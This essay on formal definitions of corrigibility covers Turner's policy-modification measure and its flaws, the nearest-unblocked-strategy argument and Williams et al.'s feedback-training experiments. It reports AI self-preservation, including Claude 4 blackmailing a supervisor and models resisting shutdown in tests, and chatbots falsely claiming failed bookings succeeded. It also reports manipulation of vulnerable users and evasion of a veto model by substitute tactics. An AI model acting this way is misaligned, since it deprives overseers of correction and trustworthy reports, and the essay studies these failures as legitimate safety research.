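# Manipulation and Legitimate Influence in Formal Definitions of Corrigibility

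## What corrigibility asks for, and how formal models represent it

A corrigible AI system lets people modify it or stop it, and does not manipulate them while they decide. Robert Miles suggested the word, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced it to the research literature in *Corrigibility*. They were worried about systems at or above human intelligence. A system that pursues some goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping the goal, so by default it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change it. It might disable the off switch, or persuade the person at the switch not to use it. Researchers have found the second kind of resistance much harder to define precisely.

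Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a very capable chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. Suppose the user would rather stop. The chatbot can ignore the request, say by opening a new chat window and carrying on, or it can steer the conversation beforehand so that the user never makes the request. Correction fails in both cases, first because the user's decision has no effect, and second because the chatbot has determined what the user decides, even though that decision still takes effect.

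Companion apps already use a mild form of the second tactic. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play the user in short chats with six popular apps and end each chat with a goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes with one of six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?") and curiosity, such as offering a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. These results show that a sentence or two at the right moment can keep people chatting after they have said they want to leave. They don't show an AI defending itself against correction, since the companies earn money from longer sessions.

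Models have also openly resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. Thorstad (2026) reviews these tests in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and thinks they support only modest conclusions. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails and blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept going between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that this was a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that a team at DeepMind removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

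### The conditions of 2015 and a shorter definition

Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
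4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any agent it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

The list does not define manipulation. For its mathematics, the paper then narrows the subject to a single shutdown button, treated as a small-scale version of corrigibility. The ban on manipulation becomes a requirement that the system's payoff give it no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of the button. This requirement is much easier to state mathematically, but it covers only influence on whether the button is pressed, so an AI that manipulates its programmers about anything else can satisfy it.

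Later authors have often used the narrow version. Thorstad restates all four conditions but sets aside the one on manipulation as beyond his scope. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines corrigibility by the formal shutdown requirements and adds a separate reward for truthfulness, which the AI earns only if every sentence it utters is true. Truthfulness in this sense is a different condition from the one on manipulation in the original list.

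The alignment researcher Alex Turner prefers a two-part definition of corrigibility, in which the AI lets people correct it, meaning that they can change its policy, and does not manipulate them. Neither part is enough alone. A system that accepts every correction can still follow its own plan by controlling which corrections people want to make. Ruling out manipulation does not stop a system from locking its controls, which would leave people unable to correct it even if they judged the situation correctly.

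Even together, the two parts do not guarantee good behaviour. An AI could regularly do some harm and still be corrigible, provided that people could stop it and it did not interfere with their judgement. Nayebi proves a version of this in a one-round game between a human and an assistant. Some policies in the game meet the shutdown requirements but harm the human on average, while others violate the requirements but help the human on average. A model of corrigibility therefore has to represent who can change the system's course separately from whether the outcomes are good.

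### The chatbot as a two-player model

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out in its standard form. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states, the ways the world can be;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
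- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each step.

The transition function specifies the environment dynamics, the rules for how one state leads to the next. No player can change these rules. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and solving the model means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the model also includes a human, the next state depends on both players' actions, and the human has a policy too, which maps what the person knows to what the person does.

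Carey and Everitt represent their chatbot as a causal model with six variables, in which a rule computes each variable from earlier ones.

- L is what the user wants: 1 if the conversation is worth having for them, 0 if it is not. Each is equally likely.
- M is the chatbot's first action: 0 for plain talk, 1 for manipulation.
- H is the user's request: 1 for "continue", 0 for "stop". After plain talk H equals L. After manipulation H is the opposite of L.
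- O is the chatbot's second action, which it chooses after seeing the request: 1 to continue, 0 to shut down.
- S records whether the chatbot is still running, and simply equals O.
- U is the user's payoff, S × (2L − 1). It comes to +1 for a conversation the user wants, −1 for one the user does not want, and 0 after shutdown.

The rule for H is the human's policy. Carey and Everitt treat it as a fixed part of the environment because they want to study the chatbot's decision.

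Manipulation in this model oddly reverses the request even for users who were happy to stay. The replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded suggest a variant, the hook, which sets H to 1 whatever the user wants. The table gives the results for both kinds of manipulation, calculated directly from the rules.

| The chatbot's policy | User who wants to stay | User who wants to leave | User's average payoff | Conversations that continue |
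|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain talk, then obey | continues, +1 | stops, 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Plain talk, then always continue | continues, +1 | continues, −1 | 0 | 100% |
| Hook, then obey | continues, +1 | continues, −1 | 0 | 100% |
| Reverse the request, then obey | stops, 0 | continues, −1 | −1/2 | 50% |
| Reverse the request, then do the opposite of it | continues, +1 | stops, 0 | 1/2 | 50% |

Ignoring the user and manipulating the user into continuing the conversation have the same values in every column. A chatbot whose only goal is to keep conversations going is therefore indifferent between them, and it prefers both to honest obedience. If engineers train it to obey and change nothing else, it can still use manipulation to recover everything it lost.

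In the last row, the chatbot manipulates the user and then disobeys. The two errors cancel, so the user does exactly as well as with the honest chatbot. An observer therefore cannot tell from the average payoff whether the user is in control. The difference appears only if circumstances change, for example if the user comes to care about having the request followed.

Questions about changed circumstances require interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand and cut it off from its usual causes. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces the rule that produces the request with the constant 0 and leaves every other rule alone. Carey and Everitt define obedience as certain shutdown under do(H = 0). Observation alone can't test for this, because nobody asks to stop after a hook. Even a complete log of conversations contains no ignored requests, so a chatbot that would have obeyed looks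 the same as one that would not. Setting H to 0 separates them. But the chatbot in the third row passes the test, because the intervention supplies the request that the hook had suppressed and so removes the chatbot's influence on the user from the calculation.

### The human inside the environment

No useful assistant could meet a requirement to have no effect on H at all. In the model, this would mean that the probability of each request is the same whatever the chatbot does first. But people decide what to ask for next partly based on the last answer, and a warning works only if it changes someone's decisions. An assistant can also affect people by staying silent. In the game that Nayebi studies, the assistant can wait for the human's approval before it acts, and he points out, following earlier work by Garber and colleagues, that waiting itself conveys information to the human.

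The problem arises because the mathematics treats a person's reactions as part of the environment of a reward-maximising AI, like the weather or the battery level. Carroll and colleagues make this explicit by adding to the state a variable for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function specifies how the AI's actions change this variable. An AI that does well in such a model will exploit whatever regularities raise its reward, and the transition function does not mark any of them as off limits.

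The first small model that Soares and colleagues studied cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. In it, the AI acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The model represents the programmers only by the probability that they press the button, which depends on the AI's first action. To study manipulation, Soares and colleagues looked at actions that serve the AI's ordinary goal less well and make a press less likely. They warned that this pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an AI might spend extra effort to make sure that a new subsystem is corrigible, and programmers who see this might be less inclined to press the button. This effort deceives nobody, but the model represents it just as it would a lie with the same effects on the AI's goal and on the chance of a press.

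Outside the formal literature, authors mostly distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence by how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, the part that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes influencing people without their full awareness or understanding from using honest argument to lead them to beliefs they authentically endorse. These descriptions match ordinary usage well, but the small chatbot model has no variable for awareness or endorsement, so a modeller would have to add one before using either definition.

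A definition closer to what such models contain is that influence is manipulative if it steers a person's decision whatever their goals are, and legitimate if the decision still depends on those goals afterwards. Suppose the chatbot truthfully mentions that the recipe the user asked for is one message away. More users stay, but the ones who stay are those who want the recipe, whereas after the hook everybody stays. The definition separates these two cases without referring to awareness, and it works well enough as a starting point.

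Requiring only that H depend on L leaves a gap, which the table already shows. When the chatbot reverses the request, H still depends completely on L, but it is the opposite of what the user wants. So "depends on" has to mean something like "serves", and the model needs to contain the user's goals to check whether a request serves them. In the example, L is given. For real people, whose wants are partly unformed and may change during the conversation, somebody has to specify L.

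Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that mathematics alone could ever separate manipulation from legitimate influence. In one of their examples, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories until he comes to want them, which most readers will find objectionable. They then change the story but keep every number and transition the same, and under some of the alternative stories the same influence seems desirable. They conclude that the right standard for judging the AI may sometimes be impossible to determine from the formal structure. If so, the modeller has to supply the distinction and decide where to put it. The most direct choice is to put it in the environment dynamics, as Turner does in a toy game where a human and an AI decide the colour of a room.

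## Writing manipulation into the environment's rules

In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Turner (2021) tries to measure how much an AI lets a human correct it. In his first example, an agent starts in state B of an environment with three states, A, B and C. If its first move is to disable correction, it moves freely among the three states until the episode ends. After any other first move, the human replaces its policy with one that always heads for A. The agent counts as corrigible exactly when it doesn't disable correction. But this yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish an agent that the human can redirect only to A from one that the human can send to either A or B, even though the first seems less corrigible.

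### Players whose policies can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has rules for how the world changes but not for how a player's policy changes. A correction changes the policy, so Turner adds a rule for policy changes. His game between a human and an AI keeps the states, actions and transition function but drops the reward function. The transition function, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬᴵ), now depends on both the human's action aᴴ and the AI's action aᴬᴵ. The new rule is a policy-modification function, f(π, s, aᴴ, aᴬᴵ), which takes a player's current policy π, the state s and both actions, and returns the policy that player follows next.

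Each turn then runs in a fixed order.

1. The human and the AI each take the action that their current policy prescribes in the current state.
2. T determines the next state from the old state and the two actions.
3. f determines each player's next policy. If nothing has happened to change a policy, f returns the same one.

Turner calls f a bridging law because it connects actions in the world to changes in how the players will behave. Typing new code at a terminal is an ordinary action, and f makes the AI run that code from the next turn on. Since f applies to both players, a modeller could also use it to model how a conversation changes a person's later behaviour. Neither player controls T or f. Turner also doesn't assume that either player is trying to maximise anything, so the game describes what the players can do to each other without specifying what they want.

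### Painting the room

In Turner's example, the human and the AI decide the colour of a room whose walls start out blue. The state records the colour and whether a correction terminal is on. Only the AI's action has an effect on the first turn, but both players' actions do after that. The human can *attempt* a colour, *determine* a colour or, if the terminal is on, use it to give the AI any new policy. The table lists the AI's options, with red standing for either colour.

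| The AI's action | What happens to the walls | What happens to a policy the human enters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The human's action decides | It takes effect |
| Persuade (red) | Red if the human only attempts blue, blue if the human determines blue | It takes effect |
| Manipulate (red, x%) | With probability x%, red whatever the human does | With the same probability, the AI discards it |
| Force (red) | Red for certain | The AI discards it |
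| Switch the terminal off | The human's action decides | It takes effect this turn, but the human can enter no more from the next turn |

x can be any number strictly between 0 and 100. Suppose the walls are blue, the human enters a new policy, and the AI manipulates towards red with a 30% chance of success. If the manipulation succeeds, the walls turn red and the AI keeps its old policy. Otherwise, the AI follows the new policy from the next turn.

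Only these entries distinguish persuasion from manipulation. They contain no information about lies, arguments or feelings, and force is manipulation with x set to 100. A robot arm that knocks the brush out of the painter's hand half the time would have the same entry as a lie that works half the time. Turner acknowledges that outside the toy model, an AI overrides people by exploiting how they make decisions, for example with biased information or emotional pressure. The model includes only the result of that process. One commenter objected that a modeller would have to define every real form of manipulation in this way, and that an AI could freely use any form left out.

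The rules also show why an AI might override the human. An AI that gets more reward for red walls than for blue ones does best by forcing red, because no other action is as certain to make the walls red. Turner notes that forcing the higher-reward colour is likewise best for almost every reward function that depends only on the state. The exceptions are reward functions that value the colours equally.

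### Counting the corrections a human can make

Turner's measure, policy-modification corrigibility, scores an AI's policy at turn t by what the human can do to it by a later turn n:

Corrigibility(πᴬᴵₜ | sₜ, n) = max over p of I(πᴴₜ ; πᴬᴵₙ | sₜ, πᴬᴵₜ)

Here πᴴₜ is the human's current policy, πᴬᴵₙ is the AI's policy at turn n, and I denotes mutual information. The bar means that the current state and the AI's current policy are known. The maximum is over p, the probability distributions over the policies that Turner calls cognitively accessible to the human.

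The formula adapts a measure called empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate with a corkscrew in *Empowerment*. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment measures these options by treating an agent's actions as messages sent through a channel and what the agent later senses as the messages received. It equals the channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can carry. When every action has one definite result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce, so eight possible results give 3 bits.

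When chance is involved, the calculation also needs entropy and mutual information. The entropy of a variable, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures how uncertain its value is. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. In Turner's version, X is the human's current policy and Y is the AI's later policy. The score is how much an observer could learn about the AI's later policy from the human's current one, using the probabilities for the human's policies that make this amount largest.

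Turner stresses that the formula relates policies to policies, not actions to actions. It therefore measures reprogramming rather than ordinary obedience. An AI with a fixed policy of copying the human, jumping left whenever the human jumps left, scores nothing because its policy never changes. The honest chatbot in Carey and Everitt's model would score nothing for the same reason, although it obeys every request to stop. It would get credit only if a modeller described a request to stop as an edit that replaces the chatbot's policy with one that does nothing.

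The following example does not come from Turner. Suppose the room-painting game has reached a turn on which the human can act. The human has four accessible policies. Each enters a different new policy at the terminal, and none of these new policies is the one the AI currently follows. Let n be the next turn.

- **The AI does nothing.** Each edit takes effect, so the human's policy settles which of the four the AI follows. The score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
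- **The AI manipulates with 50% success.** Half the time it discards the edit and keeps its old policy. The best case for the human is to make the four edits equally likely. The AI then keeps its old policy with probability 1/2 and follows each new one with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2 bits. An observer who knew which edit the human had entered would still not know whether it went through, and that coin toss is worth 1 bit. The score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
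- **The AI forces a colour.** It keeps its old policy whatever the human enters, so the human's policy reveals nothing about it. The score is 0.

In general, manipulation that succeeds with probability q leaves 2 × (1 − q) bits. This fits Turner's claim that an AI becomes less corrigible the more it manipulates.

The choice of n makes a large difference, however. Suppose the AI manipulates with 50% success on every turn until an edit gets through, and the human keeps entering the same edit. After k turns, the chance that the AI has discarded every attempt is (1/2)ᵏ, so the score is 2 × (1 − (1/2)ᵏ). It reaches 1.75 bits after three turns and about 1.998 after ten. With a late enough n, a persistent manipulator scores almost the same as an honest AI, as long as the human is equally persistent. This is reasonable if the human has plenty of time, but not if the AI could do serious damage in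 the meantime.

The score also depends on the starting turn. An AI that switches off the terminal on the first turn scores 0, because the human never gets to enter anything. If it switches off the terminal on a later turn, just as the human enters an edit, the edit still takes effect and the score from that turn is the full 2 bits. Measured from the following turn, the score is 0 unless the AI switches the terminal back on. In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, tailcalled asked how to choose n, and whether to fix one value or add up the scores for many. People also have memories, so what they do depends on more than the current state. To the AI, this can look as if the human's policy were changing over time, which makes it unclear whether the AI should be corrigible only to the human's initial policy or also to the later ones.

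### The policies that a human could follow

Turner argues that persuasion leaves the score unchanged, because the human presumably has accessible policies that ignore persuasion, "if they put their mind to it". The argument therefore depends on a second modelling choice, which is the set of policies the human can actually follow. The transition function lets a determined human resist persuasion, but that helps only if this set includes a policy of resisting.

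Extending the worked example shows how much the score depends on what the modeller puts in the accessible set. Suppose the AI argues for one of the four new policies, and its arguments redirect any edit that the human merely attempts, but none that the human is determined to make. If the accessible set contains a determined version of each edit, the score is 2 bits. If the human can only attempt edits, because they are tired or very young, all four attempts end in the policy the AI argued for, and the score is 0. The AI says the same words in both cases and only the accessible set differs, yet the AI's influence reduces the score in the second case and not in the first.

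The same rule gives odd results for familiar cases. The guilt-laden goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in companion apps would probably count as persuasion, since a determined user can still close the app. A truthful warning that the red paint is poisonous might count as manipulation if no sane painter could bring themselves to ignore it. The modeller can avoid this by declaring that ignoring the warning is accessible, but then the result comes from that declaration rather than from the mathematics. Turner also describes the difference between persuasion and manipulation as whether a person's choices, say of shoes, still vary with what they want. The formula can't be used to test this because it contains no variable for what the human wants.

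The accessible set matters even more because the formula takes a maximum. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment assumes an agent can freely choose any action, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. The same is true of Turner's measure. If an AI talks 99 people in 100 out of ever touching the terminal, its score doesn't fall, as long as the modeller assumes that anyone could ignore the AI. This is sensible for some purposes, because a person who has never wanted to change the AI may still be able to. But much manipulation works by making people unlikely to do things they are still able to do.

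The score also depends on when the manipulation happens. Suppose that at turn t the AI says something that makes f turn every human policy into one that enters the same edit. The score from turn t correctly drops to 0. But if the AI says it one turn earlier, the score from turn t is 2 bits, because the formula again takes the maximum over the whole accessible set, including policies the human is no longer inclined to follow. To register the earlier manipulation, the modeller would have to remove those policies from the set, and would therefore already need to know what the AI had done to the human.

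tailcalled doubted that anyone could say which human policies are reasonable to include, and gave the example of a human locked in a room with a computer. The computer gives full control over the AI's policy but requires a password. As a mathematical object, the policy of typing the right password exists, and it is no more complicated than typing a wrong one. If the set contains every sequence of keys a person could press, the maximum puts all its weight on the few sequences that begin with the password, and the AI gets a high score. The human, who doesn't know the password, has almost no control. A modeller can exclude those sequences by hand here, but what people know and what would occur to them is much harder to specify outside a puzzle.

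Another commenter on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* suggested replacing the set with degrees of accessibility. A policy's accessibility would be one divided by the expected cost of finding and switching to it. A policy would then count for less if it took years to discover or required people to shoot themselves in the foot. This would deal with the locked room, where finding the password could take a very long time. It would also capture manipulation that makes a policy harder to reach without ruling it out. But it requires a measure of cost to the human, and therefore some account of what is good or bad for them, which Turner's formula does not need.

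### High scores for bad arrangements

Turner himself names some of the worst cases, including a bridging law under which the AI installs the opposite of each policy the human asks for. Different requests still lead to different policies, so this AI scores as well as one that installs what the human requested. In the worked example, the AI could shift every request one place along the list of four policies and still score 2 bits, even though no request would produce the policy it named.

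Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this for a related quantity, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows. Scrambling which goal leads to which outcome does not change this quantity. In their smallest example, which has two goals, the person achieves the goal 90% of the time with a working interface and never does with the two outcomes swapped, but the mutual information is 0.9 bits in both cases. Mutual information depends on how reliably inputs and outputs go together, not on whether each input leads to the intended output, so the result carries over to Turner's measure.

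A high score for a scrambled AI is partly reasonable. Someone who knows that the AI shifts every request by one place can ask for the neighbouring policy and get the one they want, so they control the AI as fully as if it obeyed. Similarly, the chatbot that reversed a request and then did the opposite gave its user the right result. But the human has to discover the shift first, and if the AI reprograms itself only once, they may have no chance to learn from a mistake.

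An AI also scores highly if it kills the human and then changes its policy in exactly the way the human had just requested, because in a literal sense the human has corrected it. If it had killed the human a moment earlier, before the request could have any effect, it would have scored 0, which Turner lists as a case the measure gets right. The scores differ only because the request got through in the first case. Turner notes that the measure ignores the resources a human must spend on a correction, and suggests considering these separately.

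tailcalled's version of this case exploits the maximum. Imagine an AI that will do whatever people ask, on condition that they first enter its eternal torture chamber. Hardly anyone would take up the offer, but the formula looks for the human policies that give the most control and doesn't ask whether anyone would follow them. It can put all its weight on the people who walk in.

The measure also treats every difference between policies as equally important. A policy in Turner's game specifies an action for every state, including states that never occur. Suppose there are ten such states, with two actions available in each, and the human can edit only what the AI would do there. The human can then install 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, for a score of 10 bits, but none of them changes how the AI behaves. Full control over the four policies in the worked example scores only 2 bits, even though the choice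 between them might matter a great deal. Turner also noted this problem, and that an AI could steer people towards such empty edits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show the same weakness in empowerment itself. They compare two arrangements a robot could choose for a person who might have any of four goals. In one, the person gets a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, and the robot blocks the goals. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach every goal. Over three steps, the switchboard gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the useful arrangement gives about 3.7. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switchboard, and the gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

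A commenter on Turner's post made a similar argument about good and bad policies. Suppose that 10³⁰ possible AI policies are good for people and 10⁵⁰ are bad, since there are many more ways for things to go wrong. A human who can choose freely among only the good policies has log₂ 10³⁰, or about 100 bits, of control, while one who can choose only among the bad policies has about 166 bits. Giving the second human access to all the good policies too would add less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit, even though access to good policies is what matters.

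Some of these faults disappear if the human can install every possible policy, because those include the good and relevant ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines perfect corrigibility as the condition in which the supervisor can change the agent's policy to any other. It also describes this condition as optimistic, since no real supervisor could give an agent the best possible policy for every conceivable goal. If the human can install only some policies, someone must decide which ones people most need to be able to install. The commenter who gave the example of 10⁵⁰ bad policies proposed weighting possible changes by how good they are for people, or by how likely people are to want them. Weighting would also help with the empty edits, but the modeller would again have to put human goals into a measure designed to work without them.

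These counterexamples become more serious if somebody builds an AI to maximise the score. tailcalled assumed this was the purpose, as it usually is with such definitions, and asked what the AI would do. A far-reaching correction might stop it from looking for further ways to let humans edit it, so it would have a reason to offer harmless edits first, such as changes to its behaviour in situations that never arise. It could also make itself respond mainly to requests that nobody would make, which would keep correction from interfering with its other plans.

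Turner replied that he was offering a measurement of one aspect of corrigibility, "a shard of it", not a way to build a corrigible AI, and he added a note to the post saying so on 3 December 2021. He also concedes in the post that the quantity is hard to measure, that a maximal score would not give people the corrigibility they want, and that letting a smart AI optimise it would be unsafe. This answers tailcalled's point about incentives. It is a weaker answer to the locked room and the 10⁵⁰ bad policies, because nobody is optimising anything in those cases and the measurement still overstates the human's useful control.

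## How manipulation that nobody listed escapes the definition

In a December 2021 comment on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the forum user tailcalled objected to Turner's choice to write manipulation into the rules of the wall-painting game. The user granted that this is easy in a toy example, but wrote that in real applications "anything that you forget to define as manipulation is fully up for grabs".

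Turner's reply that he was only proposing a measurement doesn't fully answer this objection, because an omission makes the measurement wrong too. Suppose the AI mentions its faults only late at night, when the human is too tired to open the correction terminal. Turner's game has no entry for this, so a modeller would have to record the AI as doing nothing, and with four possible edits it would score the full 2 bits. The omission matters more if somebody trains an AI on real people, because training rewards whatever changes their decisions, including effects that the modeller's rules leave out.

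### Why a banned act has a close substitute

tailcalled was drawing on an older argument, which goes by the name of its conclusion, the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more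 penalty the AI goes back to the landladies, and all seems well until it learns how to make human brains produce their own opiates.

In each round of the story, the AI has a payoff function Uᵢ, and the best policy it can find, Xᵢ, is one that people dislike. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ, which gives a new payoff function Uᵢ₊₁. The AI's behaviour then looks acceptable until its options expand and the best policy becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but falls just outside the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the AI was probably attempting the banned behaviour because it scored highly. A close variant will often score nearly as well, so a search for high scores should be expected to find one.

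Arbital lists three conditions that the argument needs. The AI must choose acts by their consequences, or by some other search that can find a similar act when one is blocked. The range of possible acts must be too rich for anyone to check every act similar to a banned one. The programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight amounts to playing the centre. A good chess program fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly and nobody needs to patch the program's definition of one.

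Influence on people seems to meet all three conditions. An AI that gains from a particular human decision has a reason to search for whatever produces it. The AI can choose from countless things to say to a person, and many ways and moments to say them. And nobody has an exact definition of good influence, or the penalty would be unnecessary. A penalty on "manipulation" therefore doesn't remove the AI's reason to seek the decision, and the AI still gains if it brings the decision about through an act that doesn't fit the programmers' description of manipulation.

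### What each new entry on the list achieves

In this invented example, an AI advises operators on whether to keep or replace it, and it earns 100 points whenever an operator keeps it. Half of the operators have goals that favour keeping it, and they keep it whatever the AI says. The other half have goals that favour replacing it, and the AI's tactics differ only in how many of these operators keep it as a result.

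| Tactic | Operators who want to replace the AI but keep it | AI's average payoff before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about its error rate | 96% | 98 |
| Make the operator feel guilty | 92% | 96 |
| Give a true but one-sided summary | 90% | 95 |
| Raise the question when the operator is exhausted | 88% | 94 |
| Get a colleague to plead for it | 86% | 93 |
| Give a full and balanced summary | 0% | 50 |

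With no penalties, the AI lies and scores 98 points. The engineers discover this and deduct 100 points for every lie, which lowers the score for lying to −2, so the AI switches to guilt, which scores 96. The engineers add guilt to the list of penalized tactics, then the one-sided summary, then the badly timed question. With all four tactics on the list, the AI gets a colleague to plead for it and still scores 93, 5 points less than it first got by lying. Among the operators who want to replace the AI, the share who succeed has risen from 4% to 14%, whereas balanced advice would have let all of them do it.

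A larger penalty would change nothing, because the AI already avoids every act on the list and so never incurs the 100-point penalty. The size matters only if the penalty is too small. If the penalty for lying were 1 point, lying would be worth 97, still more than guilt, and the AI would go on lying.

The engineers have difficulty because the payoffs fall slowly from one tactic to the next. If the remaining unlisted tactics were worth 92, 91, 90 and so on, the engineers would need 43 more entries before balanced advice became the AI's best option. If guilt and every other substitute had worked on only 4% of the operators who wanted a replacement, the payoff would have dropped from 98 to 52 after the first entry, and the ban on lying would have removed nearly all of the harm. So a list can be useful, but its value depends on how good the best unlisted substitute is. The engineers usually can't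 know that, because they would have listed the substitute if they had thought of it.

Paul, a commenter on the Arbital entry, accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties, because the design is so plainly doomed. He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. His opponent bet that even an AI designed to do what its overseers approve of would, once somebody worked out the details, end up picking the highest-scoring option from a very large set.

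### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots fit Paul's expectations in that nobody writes out their goals by hand. But a developer can train a chatbot towards higher user ratings while removing any bad behaviour the developer recognises, which is close to giving it a goal with a list of exceptions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

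Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by things like gambling or violence. In the second, it had to book tickets with a tool that always returned an error, which the user could not see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth they asked political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They retrained the chatbot on both groups and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

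Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory closely. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded.

At first every simulated user rewarded this kind of behaviour. In a second version of the therapy setting, as few as 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The cues did not have to be obvious, because the chatbot also learned to exploit users who liked red when the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. When both groups opened with identical messages,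 it had to tell them apart during the conversation and often got it wrong, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried, which included a detailed set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, worked best everywhere.

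The booking results come closest to a direct test of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. The veto stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error, and the vetoing model often did not veto it. In the therapy and political settings, the veto caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that were not vetoed.

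These experiments show that the substitution can happen without anyone writing down a goal or a penalty. They are weak evidence of how often it happens with real users, because Williams and colleagues simulated all of the feedback. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail, or for harmful choices to reliably lead to better ratings. They found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the effect is not limited to one model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that OpenAI publicly linked learning from user feedback to sycophancy in 2025, though flattering users is very different from singling out the vulnerable ones.

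### The same sentence for two listeners

The therapy results also show why the engineers can't finish the list by working harder. The same act can inform one person and manipulate another, so a list can't sort every act as either manipulative or not. Suppose an AI truthfully tells its operator, "If you switch me off now, tonight's backup will fail." One operator checks the schedule, waits an hour and then switches it off. Another is so afraid of being blamed for lost data that they never try to switch it off again. On the working definition of manipulation, the warning informed the first operator, whose decision still depends on what they want, and manipulated the second, whose decision no longer does.

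If the engineers ban the sentence, the first operator loses a warning that they needed. If they allow it, the AI can use it selectively on people like the second operator. Whether a sentence is manipulative depends on who hears it, so a complete list would have to cover every pairing of sentence and listener. Turner's policy-modification function could treat different people differently, but somebody has to specify how. A thousand messages and a thousand kinds of listener make a million pairs, and accounting for the time of day or what the AI said earlier would add more cases.

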